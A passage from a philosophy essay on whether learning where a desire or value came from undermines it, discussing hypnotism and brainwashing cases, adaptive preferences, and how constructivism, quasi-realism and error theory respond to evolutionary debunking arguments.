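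Some of the original intuition may also come from how strange and undignified the wish is. If the hypnotist had instead made Marta want her sister to be happy, for her sister's own sake, few people would urge her to give up that desire after seeing the video, even though it would be no more authentically hers. The hypnotist's role may also matter because Marta might well resent the hypnotist. She might mind the same wish much less if it had come from a fever. Lillehammer (2022), in *Debunking what?*, suggests that debunking arguments in ethics are interesting partly because no one likes to be made a fool of.

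### What the Humean and Schechter still disagree about

To isolate the disagreement, suppose that Marta wants to dance like a chicken for its own sake and has just seen the video. Her wish is a day old and harmless, it conflicts with nothing else she wants, and she is neither glad nor sorry to have it.

Schechter would say that her wish is now less rational. Before she saw the video, she could suppose that the wish came from some playful streak in her character, which would have explained how she came to have a wish that was her own. The video rules out that explanation, just as learning about the astrobiologist's pranks ruled out the obvious explanation of how your beliefs about Europa came to be true. This is probably the best way to apply his account to the case, because it explains why learning about the hypnotist is worse for the wish's rationality than learning nothing about its origin.

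A Humean can agree that Marta has learned something about herself, but denies that it counts against the wish. Fehige (2001) points out in *Instrumentalism* that whether we accept the Humean's refusal to call ends rational or irrational depends on what we count as an end. On his view, roughly, something is dear to you if fully representing it to yourself would please you. A drug could make you enthusiastic about anything, which is a problem for this view, but he suggests that many such problems disappear if we ask how you would feel in a cool hour, when you are sober, awake and undisturbed by other thoughts.

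This lets the Humean agree with much of the ordinary reaction to the case. If the idea of dancing like a chicken thrills Marta only while she is in a trance, dancing like a chicken was never one of her ends, and she can ignore it without the Humean having to call any end irrational. But if the idea still delights her at her desk on Tuesday, it passes the test. Fehige says that we can exclude any troublesome case from the concept we are defining, so a Humean could add that an end must not come from a hypnotist. But that would make Schechter's authenticity condition part of the definition of an end, which amounts to accepting it. A Humean who still disagrees with Schechter has to say that nothing is wrong with the wish Marta has on Tuesday.

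The variations seem to favour the Humean, since in most of them Marta's other desires or her beliefs explain what the origin appeared to explain. In the stripped-down case, the intuition that the video counts against her wish is weak, and Schechter has little else to appeal to. The version with the implanted endorsement is the most awkward for the Humean, because none of Marta's desires conflict and something still seems wrong. To explain what is wrong, Schechter would have to say what makes a desire authentically hers. Pigliucci points out that our preferences have to come from somewhere. He doesn't think he has to reconsider his love of symphonies because he heard them, and no atonal music, as a child.

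## Does it matter that a desire was implanted or shaped by narrow options?

Philosophers who write about autonomy, or self-government, have offered several accounts of what makes a desire authentically someone's own. On their view, an implanted desire lacks authority, even if it involves no mistake. It doesn't represent the person's own standpoint, so when she acts on it, her action is less fully her own.

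Consent shows how this could happen. Someone who hands a robber their wallet may say "take it", even eagerly, but that doesn't make the wallet the robber's. Enoch (2020) uses this example in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* to show that consent has its usual force only against a suitable background. The words "take it" aren't false, since they make no claim, but the way the robber got them prevents them from transferring ownership. If desires can lose their authority in a similar way, the Humean argument has a gap even if its third step is true.

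### Ann and Beth

The best-known example comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours and loves it. Beth, an equally talented colleague, has thought hard about how she wants to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's competing values with Ann's overnight. The next morning Beth wants to devote her life to philosophy and has no doubts about it.

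Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, discusses such pairs of "psychological twins" and finds it intuitive that only the twin with the ordinary past holds her values autonomously. If Ann and Beth now have the same beliefs, desires and abilities, only their pasts can explain this difference in autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this historical view with one that treats autonomy as a "snapshot" property, like a brick's weight, which doesn't depend on how the brick got that weight.

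David Shoemaker instead looks for a present difference, suggesting that mind-controlled people can't critically examine their implanted values. Weimer replies that the brainwashers can leave Beth able to reflect as well as Ann can. They can make the new values so central to Beth that she mostly uses them to judge everything else.

Defenders of the historical view still have to specify which histories are bad. According to Weimer, Mele's condition has two main parts: the person acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities to control her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and as a result she is practically unable to get rid of it. Beth's love of long hours seems to meet both parts. Marta's wish to dance like a chicken may meet only the first, since the hypnotist bypassed her judgement but she could perhaps drop the wish if she tried.

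On John Christman's original test, a desire is autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved, provided that this approval doesn't come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. His later version depends on whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on it in light of its history. Suppose Beth learns that she was brainwashed. If she is horrified and feels alienated from her love of long hours, the desire fails the test. But she now has Ann's values, so she might well be grateful for the brainwashing, and the desire could then pass. Weimer objects that her reaction depends on her present psychology, which the brainwashers changed.

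Asking instead whether Beth would have agreed the day before gives the expected verdict here, since she would certainly have refused. But this test wouldn't work for values that people acquire in early childhood, because a baby has no opinion about how its parents should bring it up.

### Is it enough to endorse the desire now?

Harry Frankfurt accepts the result that troubles Weimer. He holds that if a person acts on a desire and is wholeheartedly behind it, then for his moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). His only other condition is that the desire fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology. Beth meets both conditions on the morning after, so on this view she is as responsible for her long hours as Ann is for hers.

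Frankfurt's example of a willing drug addict makes this view attractive. The addict would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but he is glad to have the craving. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, explains that we may still hold him responsible to the degree that he has made his will his own by endorsing it. Mele describes an opposite case, in which Alice, an addiction specialist, carefully decides to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous but can't stop wanting heroin. Although her craving came from her own careful decision, she no longer governs herself in this respect. A person's present attitudes therefore matter, whatever we think about the history of their desires.

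Talbert also defends Frankfurt's conclusion about manipulated people. In another of Mele's examples, manipulators turn a woman, also called Beth, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert thinks it is reasonable to blame her if she then maliciously injures someone, because blame is a response to ill will and her ill will is real. Mele thinks it is easy to be drawn to the opposite verdict when an exceptionally kind person, who worked hard to become kind, wakes up with a killer's values.

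Even if Talbert is right about blame, the new values may lack authority. Enoch points out that whether a choice is fully autonomous doesn't settle whether the person is responsible for it. Beth's victim could be right to resent her while her old friends are right to think that the malice isn't really hers. Frankfurt's view is less convincing on whether the malice is hers, because the brainwashers could implant the endorsement along with the desire, as the hypnotist did in one version of Marta's story. His critics ask what gives the endorsement its authority, and if the answer is a further endorsement, they can ask the same question about that one.

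### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox wants some grapes, finds that it can't reach them, and decides that they are sour, though nobody has brainwashed it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster made this the standard example of an *adaptive preference*, one that changes to suit the available options. He reserved the term for unconscious changes. He called deliberate ones "character planning" and thought they were more compatible with autonomy.

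The fox still likes sweet fruit as much as it ever did, but part of its trouble is that it believes the grapes are sour without evidence. They would be out of reach whether they were sweet or sour, so being out of reach doesn't show that they are sour, and a fox that noticed this should give up the belief.

Enoch describes a purer case. A teenager ranks three careers: composer first, philosopher second and lawyer third. She then learns that she will never be a great composer, and takes up philosophy. Her preferences have not yet adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would now turn down a great composer's career if offered one.

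Enoch thinks there is often something irrational about this kind of change, even when it makes the person's life go better. Her preference changed because having the old one was painful, not because she learned anything that made composing less worthwhile. He compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone will pay you to believe it. The money gives you a reason to have the belief but is no evidence that it is true.

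However, this comparison assumes that composing has worth that doesn't depend on her wanting to do it. Enoch admits in a footnote that his claim couldn't be true as stated if preferences determined what is desirable, though he believes a revised version would still hold. A Humean will say that if she wanted to compose for its own sake, there was nothing for her to get wrong about composing, and so no evidence for her to ignore.

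Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He counts such a preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never does reflect. The teenager's preference presumably passes this test, since she has found work she can do well, and it is hard to see what she would gain by longing for the career she can't have. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some of these preferences are irrational because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. Someone might keep saying that she wants a creative career while quietly counting more and more jobs as creative. But this is a fault in her reasoning, and an ultimate preference needn't rest on any reasoning.

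### Preferences that injustice has shaped

Endorsement is less reassuring in another of Enoch's examples. A woman grows up in a strongly patriarchal society in which wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to do the same and has no wish at all to be different. Enoch thinks that her wholehearted endorsement may only show how deep the oppression has gone. He doesn't think the content of her preference disqualifies it. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society where nobody expected it of her, and the choice could be fully her own.

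He proposes that a preference is less autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it, and that the loss of autonomy depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. The fox's preference is not less autonomous in this way, since nobody wronged the fox. But if the grapes had been within reach and rightfully the fox's, and Aesop had taken them away, the same change of preference would be nonautonomous.

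An injustice that is merely among a desire's causes isn't enough. Suppose a kidnapper locks you in a room for years with a piano and not much else, and you come out loving to play. The kidnapping led to your love of the piano, but the fact that it was unjust seems to have played no part. Enoch has no precise account of which causal routes count, and relies on our usually being able to recognize a deviant one.

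The dean wronged Beth, so this proposal explains her case too. It wouldn't cover her case if she had instead woken up with Ann's values after a stroke, but Enoch means it to describe only one of several ways a preference can fall short of autonomy.

Pettigrew (2024) objects in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that oppression can also produce preferences that seem perfectly autonomous. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always liked to solve his problems alone. Since he can't stop the street attacks and police intimidation by himself, he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value their collective work so much that he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression shaped this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call choices based on it nonautonomous.

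Enoch has a possible answer, because he allows that people can make a preference their own, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its origin and then endorsing it. The activist may well have done this, but the woman who starves herself might say that she has too. Enoch would then have to show that injustice also shaped her endorsement but not the activist's.

Pettigrew also suspects that the proposal is circular. A society might lead women to care somewhat more about others and men to care somewhat more about themselves, and then give both sexes roles that satisfy these preferences. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are autonomous, but on Enoch's account their autonomy depends on whether the society is unjust. This is a problem only where nothing else settles whether the society is unjust. If it also keeps girls out of school,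 we can see that it wrongs them without working out which of their preferences are autonomous.

### Where first values come from

Any such account has to allow for an ordinary upbringing. Nobody can choose all of their values, because choosing a value requires some standard to choose it by. If you decided to value honesty because it lets people trust each other, you already cared about trust, and if you chose to care about trust, you did so because of an earlier value. This can't go back forever, so a person's first values must come from outside. An external origin therefore can't be enough to deprive a desire of authority. Otherwise no desire would have any, and Ann would be no better off than Beth.

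The historical view can avoid this problem if it requires only the *absence* of a bad history. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs, desires and values already in place. She has never chosen anything, but if such a being is possible and can shed any of her values, Mele sees no obstacle to her holding them autonomously. Beth's situation is different because, without her consent, the brainwashers destroyed values she had worked out for herself. Athena had no earlier values to destroy, and neither did Ann when she was born.

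This goes some way towards separating upbringing from manipulation. Parents, like manipulators, set out to instil values, so intent can't be the difference. A more plausible difference is that a small child has few settled values for parents to overwrite and little ability to reflect for them to bypass. But the same is true when someone indoctrinates a child from birth. The tutor who tossed a coin to decide whether Ravi should want fame may have met no resistance.

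The tutor may differ from a good parent in whether the child can later question the values it started with. A good upbringing leaves the child able to do this, while indoctrination is meant to prevent it. Mele's condition about being unable to get rid of a value captures part of the difference, and Enoch could add that indoctrination wrongs the child. But both differences come in degrees, and most childhoods combine good upbringing with some indoctrination.

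How much a manipulator changes also seems to matter. Mele describes Phil, a kind man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons reverse this belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, but now he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that many readers would feel that Phil isn't responsible for his good deed.

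In *On the incoherence of pure self-creation*, the philosopher Richard Chappell applies a compatibilist reply to an artificial system. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and autonomous even though outside causes made them what they are. Chappell had asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, about a document describing the values its training was meant to give it. Claude's output included the worry that it couldn't determine whether its endorsement of those values was itself a product of training. Chappell answered that you can be fully autonomous if your values are coherent, you endorse them on reflection, and they shape your behaviour as you would like. He cited Galen Strawson's argument that nothing could control its own origin, and added that deliberate design threatens autonomy no more than natural selection does.

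Chappell's reply answers the claim that values from outside can never be one's own, but not the worry about trained endorsement, because Beth also meets his three conditions the morning after her values are overwritten. The model's next output accepted his argument, but training could have produced that acceptance too. A better reply might be that training needn't overwrite any values the system already had, which would make the model more like Athena than like Beth. Whether that is true depends on how its developers trained it.

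### What Beth should do when she finds out

Enoch's conclusions are mainly about how others should treat such preferences. We usually have reason to let people act on what they want, and to help friends even with somewhat unwise projects, because this lets them direct their own lives. He argues that this reason weakens, perhaps to nothing, when injustice has shaped the preference. He stresses that the weakening isn't itself a reason to interfere, and that there may be many other reasons not to. Consent can also lose force. If someone lied to the teenager about her musical talent, and she then let you take her instruments, her permission may count for less than usual. Similarly, the dean can't defend himself by saying that Beth now loves her work.

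None of this settles what Beth should do once she has found the invoice. She still decides her own working hours, and her present values all favour long ones. Enoch thinks it is crude to treat preferences like itches, whose history doesn't matter because an itch gives you a reason to scratch wherever it came from. But he also thinks people so rarely recognise that a preference is adaptive and still have it that we can't be confident in our judgements about such cases. Anyone who learns where an ultimate desire came from and still has it is in much the same position.

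If Beth wants her values to be her own, she has a reason to resist the new ones, as Marta would if she had a similar wish. If Beth has no such wish, the invoice counts against her love of long hours only if authenticity is a norm on desire itself, as Schechter suggests. An implanted desire would then be defective whether or not the person minds. The feeling that Beth has lost something doesn't establish such a norm. She wanted a different life before the brainwashing, and the dean took it from her. We can say he wronged her without finding any fault in what she wants now.

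The norm is harder to accept when manipulation changes someone for the better. Suppose the brainwashers had made a cruel man kind. Enoch holds that a preference shaped by unjust means is less than fully autonomous even when those means improve it, and the man could agree that he can't take credit for his kindness. But it would be strange to tell him that learning where his kindness came from gives him a reason to care less about other people. A defender of the norm could answer that he does have such a reason but that better reasons outweigh it, or that he can make the kindness his own by endorsing it. His endorsement, though, would rest on the values the brainwashers gave him, as Beth's would.

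## Do views without independent moral facts escape debunking?

A cruel man whom brainwashers have made kind might wonder whether they happened to give him the right values. His question makes sense if kindness is good whatever anyone thinks of it, but if people's own values determine what is good, there was no independent answer for the brainwashers to get wrong.

Kahane thinks debunking arguments about value presuppose objectivism, his name for the kind of realism that Street attacks. Anti-objectivists hold that our ultimate concerns are the source of value and don't have to match any further evaluative facts. If they're right, it's hard to see why those concerns would need to come from a process that tracks such facts.

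Sinclair makes a similar point with a variant of Joyce's concept pill. Suppose you learn that a pill gave you the concept of X, and that this partly explains your beliefs about X. You can't tell whether this undermines those beliefs until you know what X is. If truths about X are truths about the ingredients of the pills you have swallowed, they may well help to explain your beliefs. The pill that gave you the concept of Napoleon seems to undermine your beliefs about him only because you already assume that he was a physical being who had nothing to do with the pill.

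### How metaethics could change a moral view

Kahane draws an odd consequence from this for Joshua Greene's and Peter Singer's evolutionary arguments against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Many people think you may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but may not push someone in front of it to save five. Greene suggests that we recoil from pushing because violence at close quarters is ancient and selection gave us a strong aversion to it, while indirect ways of killing are too recent to have had this effect. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

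If Kahane is right, this argument works only against objectivists. He mentions Bernard Williams, who opposed utilitarianism but rejected objectivism, so the argument gave him no reason to change his view. Someone who moved from Williams's metaethics to objectivism might have to give up Kantian ethics for utilitarianism without learning anything new about trolley cases or killing.

This is surprising because philosophers usually expect theories about the nature of morality not to affect particular moral views. But it's less strange than it sounds, since what counts against a claim depends on what the claim is about. Growing up beside the sea might lead you to say that it smells wonderful or that it's clean, but that influence would matter only for the second claim.

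Few people are certain of their metaethics, and partial confidence gives only partial protection. Suppose Lena is 60% confident in anti-objectivism and 40% confident in objectivism. She thinks that pushing the man is wrong, and has only her intuition to go on. If anti-objectivism is true, she is 95% sure that she is right, whatever Greene says. If objectivism is true, she was 90% sure until she read Greene and is 50% sure afterwards. Her overall confidence falls from 93% to 77%:

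before: (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.93

after: (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.77

(This assumes that Greene's explanation is correct. Kahane thinks that evolutionary stories of this kind are a long way from having the evidence they need.)

### When moral truth depends on our reactions

According to simple subjectivism, someone who calls cruelty wrong is reporting that they disapprove of it. Learning that a coin toss caused the disapproval doesn't undermine this report, for the reason given in Ravi's case. But the report can be mistaken. A pill might convince a man that he approves of his son's marriage when his behaviour at every family dinner shows that he doesn't. If he learns about the pill, he should doubt his belief that he approves. That belief could be false, whereas approval itself is neither true nor false.

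Most philosophers who think moral truth depends on minds prefer a more complex account. On Sinclair's general formula, an object has a moral property if and only if it tends to elicit a certain reaction from certain people in certain circumstances. In one possible version, an act is wrong if calm, well-informed people would condemn it after imagining it vividly. To find out whether an act is wrong, you try to get into that condition and see how you react.

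On the theory that an act is wrong if calm, informed people would disapprove of it, some facts about origins do undermine moral beliefs. If you condemned your neighbour's extension plans after a sleepless night and without seeing the drawings, your reaction is poor evidence of what you would think if you were calm and informed. Evolution is different because it shaped how calm, informed people react, and so helped determine which acts are wrong as well as our beliefs about them. Darwin imagined people raised like hive-bees, who would approve of killing their brothers even when calm and informed. If wrongness for them depends on their own reactions, they would be right that these killings are not wrong for them. If wrongness depends on the reactions of people as we actually are, their approval has no bearing on what we call wrong.

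Joyce objects that no theory of this kind captures what people mean by morality, which he takes to involve requirements that apply to people whatever they want and that everyone has reason to obey. His evidence is how people ordinarily talk. Sinclair replies that the same evidence supports the view that some moral judgements are justified, since people who thought none of their judgements justified would hardly be moralising at all. If ordinary talk is a reason to believe that moral truth is independent of minds, it is also a reason to reject the scepticism that Joyce derives from that independence. This seems right, though ordinary moral thought could still be incoherent.

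Moral beliefs may also be connected with the truth even if the truth doesn't depend on minds. *Evolutionary Debunking, Realism and Anthropocentric Metasemantics* argues that philosophers who move from debunking to subjectivism confuse what a word refers to with what determines its reference. The paper draws on David Hilbert's theory of colour. Human vision might determine which way of reflecting light we call "red", but a tomato would reflect light in that way even if nobody ever looked at it. Similarly, our reactions might determine which property "wrong" refers to, but wrong acts would have that property whatever we felt about them.

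This would let a realist explain why our moral beliefs are often true. But it would explain the hive-bee people's success equally well. Their word "wrong" would refer to whatever property their reactions picked out, and they would be just as reliable about it. A realist who hoped that humans had found the one correct morality might not find this very comforting.

### Street's constructivism

Street's alternative to realism is a form of constructivism. She thinks that what is valuable for an agent is whatever follows from the agent's evaluative attitudes, such as desires and judgements about reasons, together with the non-evaluative facts. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, quotes her as saying that it follows "as a logical or instrumental matter". Street calls her view Humean. It makes what is valuable for an agent depend entirely on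 what the agent values to begin with, whereas Christine Korsgaard's Kantian constructivism holds that some values follow from merely being an agent.

Street's complaint that reflection only tests contaminated judgements against one another doesn't apply here. For a constructivist, what is valuable for a person is whatever would survive that testing. On this view, evolution supplied the attitudes we start from, but that couldn't have led us away from the truth about value, because there was no such truth before anyone valued anything.

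Even without independent moral facts, an agent can be wrong about a particular value by misjudging what their own values imply. For example, Owen wants, for its own sake, to treat his two daughters fairly, but a pill has made him wrongly believe that fairness requires him to leave his house to the elder one. When he learns that the belief came from a pill, he should reconsider it, and he may notice that he would call the same bequest unfair in any other family.

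Suppose that Owen's wish to be fair also came from a pill. On Street's view, the effect of learning this is different. Let p be the claim that fairness to his daughters is valuable for Owen, and suppose for simplicity that p is true if he values fairness and false if he doesn't. He notices his own values fairly well, so he would believe p with probability 0.95 if he valued fairness and 0.05 if he didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 19. It stays at 19 after he learns about the pill, because the pill made him more likely to value fairness but didn't affect how well his beliefs about value match what he values.

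On Street's view, a single ultimate value can still be mistaken. If Owen's concern for fairness clashed with nearly everything else he cared about, Street could say that he was wrong to value fairness. But his values as a whole can't be mistaken in the way a realist fears, because on her view there are no independent facts about what is valuable. Vavova grants this advantage to antirealists in general. She says they needn't worry about where our values came from, since they think those values determine what is valuable.

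### Does the constructivist have the same problem?

Berker thinks that Humean constructivism is as exposed to Street's arguments as realism is. He asks how Street explains the match between our judgements and the truth about value. Her answer has to be that our attitudes cause us to judge that something is valuable and also make it valuable. Causing a judgement is one relation, and making its content true is another. (Philosophers often express the second by saying that something is valuable *in virtue of* our attitudes.)

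But realists who use third-factor replies explain the match between our value judgments and the truth about value in much the same way. In Enoch's version, an action's tendency to promote survival both helps make it good and explains why we evolved to judge it good. Berker argues that if Street may appeal to what makes something valuable, her opponents may too.

A further difficulty is whether constructivism itself counts as antirealist. Preference utilitarianism, for example, says that you ought to do whatever best serves everyone's preferences, and that you ought to do it *because* it serves them. On this theory, every fact about what you ought to do depends on attitudes, so the theory seems to count as antirealist by Street's definition. But many of its supporters would say that the principle itself holds regardless of anyone's attitudes. To classify them as realists, Street has to treat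 the principle as a further normative fact and ask whether *it* depends on attitudes.

Street then has to ask whether her own theory depends on our attitudes. If the claim that value depends on attitudes holds whatever our attitudes are, it is an independent normative truth, and she must explain how creatures like us could have discovered it. It has no causal powers, so it can't have influenced our ancestors any more than Enoch's values could. If the claim instead depends on our attitudes, then the claim that it does so must also depend on them, and so on without end. Berker allows that the same few attitudes could support the whole series, so Street doesn't need infinitely many. But he doubts that anyone else has defended such a thoroughgoing view. Even Williams and David Lewis, whom Street counts as fellow antirealists, don't qualify as antirealists by this standard.

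A less thorough antirealist could stop at the first step and accept one independent principle about what makes things valuable. They might defend it by its fit with our considered judgements, as they would any other philosophical theory, and a realist can defend the badness of pain in the same way. Berker concludes that what remains of Street's challenge is the old, general problem of how to justify relying on our most basic faculties without using them. He thinks that evolution adds little to this problem and that giving up realism doesn't solve it. Elizabeth Tropman argues that constructivists, too, must explain why our judgements match the truths they posit.

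Berker and Tropman seem to be right that constructivism doesn't escape the problem, but it matters somewhat where the risk of error lies. Owen's values could all be wrong at once if realism is true, but not if constructivism is. Street has therefore moved much of the risk from her values to her theory of value. A constructivist who is sure of the theory will think this an improvement, but it won't help someone who adopted the theory only because they were worried about their values.

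### Expressivism and talk of moral truth

Expressivists say that moral judgements express attitudes similar to desires. On this view, when you say that cruelty is wrong, you express disapproval of it rather than describe cruelty or yourself. In the simplest version, moral judgements can't be true or false. If ultimate desires escape debunking because they can't be accurate or inaccurate, moral judgements of this kind would escape for the same reason.

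However, people call moral claims true, worry that their own might be false, and say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Quasi-realists, led by Simon Blackburn, try to show that an expressivist can say all this too. On their account, saying "it is true that cruelty is wrong" adds little to saying "cruelty is wrong". The claim about everyone's approval is itself a moral claim, and it expresses disapproval of cruelty even in an imagined world where people admire it.

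This makes moral judgements easier to criticise, and so possibly easier to debunk. Sinclair points out that a debunking argument needs only the assumption that moral judgements are the sort of thing that can be justified. Quasi-realists accept that assumption, even though they think such judgements don't fundamentally represent anything.

Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, trace the standards to our attitudes towards ways of forming attitudes. For example, we think people should judge an act by its actual features and not by what others say about it. If you find that you disapprove of a colleague purely because of gossip, then by your own standard you should drop the disapproval or find a better basis for it. Here, learning the origin of a desire-like state counts against it. A Humean can reply that the origin matters only because you have another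 attitude that opposes it, as in Elga's advice about conflicting preferences. Whether Marta's wish to dance like a chicken can be debunked would then depend on whether she has any standards for how such wishes should arise. Most people have such standards for moral disapproval, but perhaps few have them for tastes.

In 2011 Street extended her dilemma to quasi-realists, who start from attitudes alone but also say that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt. We can then ask whether evolution pushed our attitudes towards such truths, away from them, or in some unrelated direction. Quasi-realists can't answer that our attitudes create the truths, because they have denied it. They therefore seem to face the same coincidence as realists.

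### What quasi-realists can reply

Allan Gibbard answers by reasoning from within moral thought. He accepts that moral truths are independent of us in the modest sense that everyday moral talk assumes, but rejects what he calls "vast" realism, on which we might be entirely unable to recognise the moral truth. Within moral thought, we can say that murder is wrong because it ends lives and that random violence is wrong because it makes people suffer. If evolution led us to disapprove of both, it led us to the truth in these cases.

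Sinclair and Chamberlain suspect that Gibbard's reply, understood this way, lists successes without explaining them, and they report that others have made the same criticism. Saying that a watch showed three o'clock at three and four o'clock at four does little to explain why it is reliable. For that we need to know how it works, and in particular why it would probably be right at five.

Dreier (2012), in *Quasi-Realism and the Problem of Unexplained Coincidence*, explores the more radical reply that there is nothing to explain. As Sinclair and Chamberlain describe his argument, disapproving of cruelty isn't a way of matching anything, so the attitude alone involves no coincidence. The quasi-realist then adds some ways of talking, including a thin notion of truth, and it's hard to see how these could create a coincidence. Dreier isn't entirely happy with this reply.

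Camil Golub objects that the added talk matters. If adopting a moral attitude amounts to thinking it true, we can ask why the attitudes we adopt are mostly true. Sinclair and Chamberlain agree, but distinguish *having* an attitude from *endorsing* it. Someone's brain chemistry might leave her with a contempt for weakness that she rejects. To endorse an attitude is, roughly, to think that it would belong to the set she would have after taking every opportunity to improve her attitudes by her own standards. It's an open question whether the attitudes she has now, or would have after careful thought, belong to that set, so it could be a coincidence if they do.

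Their own answer has three parts:

- An act's moral features depend on certain ordinary features, such as whether it causes pain.
- Well-informed, impartial reflection usually makes us aware of those ordinary features.
- When we become aware of them in this way, we usually respond with appropriate attitudes.

If all this is right, careful reflection usually leads to true moral beliefs. But each part of this account could turn out to be false. For example, reflection might hide what a humiliation was like for the person who lived through it, or pain might matter less than we now think. Sinclair and Chamberlain count this possibility of error as an advantage over constructivism, which guarantees that one particular method will reach the moral truth.

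They admit that their answer resembles Enoch's third-factor account and, like his, starts from a moral assumption. They defend this with the familiar comparison to eyesight. They also distinguish a request to explain why our moral beliefs are mostly true, which already grants that they are, from an argument that the beliefs have lost their justification. It is less clear that anyone may use moral assumptions to answer that argument. If moral assumptions are allowed, realists can use them too, so quasi-realists have no obvious advantage in explaining why our moral beliefs are mostly true.

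Quasi-realists might still claim another advantage, that they have less to explain than Enoch does. Enoch treats the goodness of survival as a further fact about the world, so he needs to explain how we came to know it. Quasi-realists hold that "survival is good" expresses an attitude, so they only need to explain why we have that attitude, which psychology and biology can do.

This works only if "cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt" is purely a moral claim. *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) argues that most people, explicitly or implicitly, understand the independence of morality as a claim about morality rather than a moral claim. Quasi-realists would then have to explain how so many people misunderstood their own words. Lillehammer and Moller (2025), in *We can believe quasi-realism*, describe a related and influential dilemma. If quasi-realists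 say everything realists say, their view seems to become realism, and if they stop short, it no longer explains what they set out to explain. On debunking at least, quasi-realism does seem to face a trade-off, because the talk of independence that makes it attractive also exposes it to Street's question.

### Error theory

Error theorists think moral claims are meant to state independent truths, and that there are no such truths. So on this view, "cruelty is wrong" and "cruelty is good" are both false. Sinclair points out that this makes debunking moral beliefs redundant. If we know that nothing is wrong, we already know that nobody is justified in believing cruelty is wrong, wherever the belief came from. Evolution may still help explain why nearly everyone holds false moral beliefs.

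Joyce's debunking argument is more cautious, since it concludes only that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs. According to Kahane, Joyce thinks that only moral claims are meant to state norms that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and that other reasons can come from what a person wants. On his view, someone who no longer believes that cruelty is wrong can still hate it, and may find it useful to keep speaking and thinking in moral terms as a fiction.

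This plan requires some desires that debunking doesn't undermine. Kahane describes a bleaker possibility, in which all claims about reasons are claims about independent norms. If debunking undermined all of those claims, nobody could justifiably believe that they had a reason to adopt the fiction, or to do anything else. Kahane calls this scepticism "debilitating". A Humean could reply that people who lost those beliefs could still act. A thirsty error theorist would still want a drink, and could get one without first deciding that there was a reason to.

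### The coherent but cruel agent

If an agent's own values settle what is valuable, an agent with terrible values can get everything right. Gibbard's example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, reasons perfectly, and has no other concern that conflicts with this one. (Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays raises a similar problem without the cruelty.)

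On Street's view, Caligula has good reason to torture people. A simple subjectivist must say that when Caligula calls torture good, he says something true. If moral truth depends on how calm, informed human beings react, torture may still be wrong, but Caligula can know this and not care without making an error. An error theorist thinks Caligula is mistaken if he believes torture is good, but no more mistaken than we are in believing it is bad.

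Quasi-realists, by contrast, can say that Caligula is wrong, and would be wrong even if the whole empire admired him. But in saying so they express their own attitudes, and Caligula could use the same words to condemn mercy. Neither would be making a mistake that logic or more information could correct. This account leaves something out only if one of them could be making some other kind of mistake.

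Street accepts that her view has this consequence. A constructivist can point out that our concern for Caligula's victims gives us reason enough to stop him, even if we find no error in his thinking. Also, unlike him, real tyrants usually have friends, fears and false beliefs, and much of their cruelty probably conflicts with something else they want. If we picture such a person when we think about Caligula, it is natural to feel that he must be making a mistake by his own standards.

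Others think any theory that implies Caligula has a reason to torture people must be wrong, because they are surer that he has none than they are of anything in the case for constructivism. Kahane considers a similar claim about the global debunking argument, that we are more certain it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun than we are of any of the argument's premises. He adds that this impression of certainty might itself have a debunking explanation. The same could be true of the conviction that Caligula is mistaken. People who treated their condemnation of cruelty as more than a personal preference may have cooperated better, and they would have benefited whether or not there was a fact for Caligula to be mistaken about.

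Street can't easily use this reply, though. Her argument leaves a choice between antirealism and scepticism about value, and Berker points out that she dismisses scepticism as implausible without arguing against it. In doing so she relies on the conviction that many of our value judgements are true, which has the same sort of history as the conviction about Caligula. If she may keep her conviction despite its origin, her opponents can ask why they may not keep theirs about Caligula.

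## How can learning where a value came from change it indirectly?

Even if Humeans are right that learning where an ultimate desire came from can't directly undermine it, learning this can still give someone a reason to change what they want or do. The ideally coherent Caligula would gain nothing from finding out why he is cruel, but real people have false beliefs and conflicting desires, and are often unsure what they want most.

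In the simplest case, a desire depends on a false belief. Parfit (2001) imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he only thinks he has a reason to. Suppose he believes there is a fire because he heard someone shout "Fire!", then learns that the shout came from a film on the television next door. Unless he has other evidence of a fire, he should stop wanting to jump. His desire to stay alive, which made him want to jump, is unchanged.

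### A taste for sweetness

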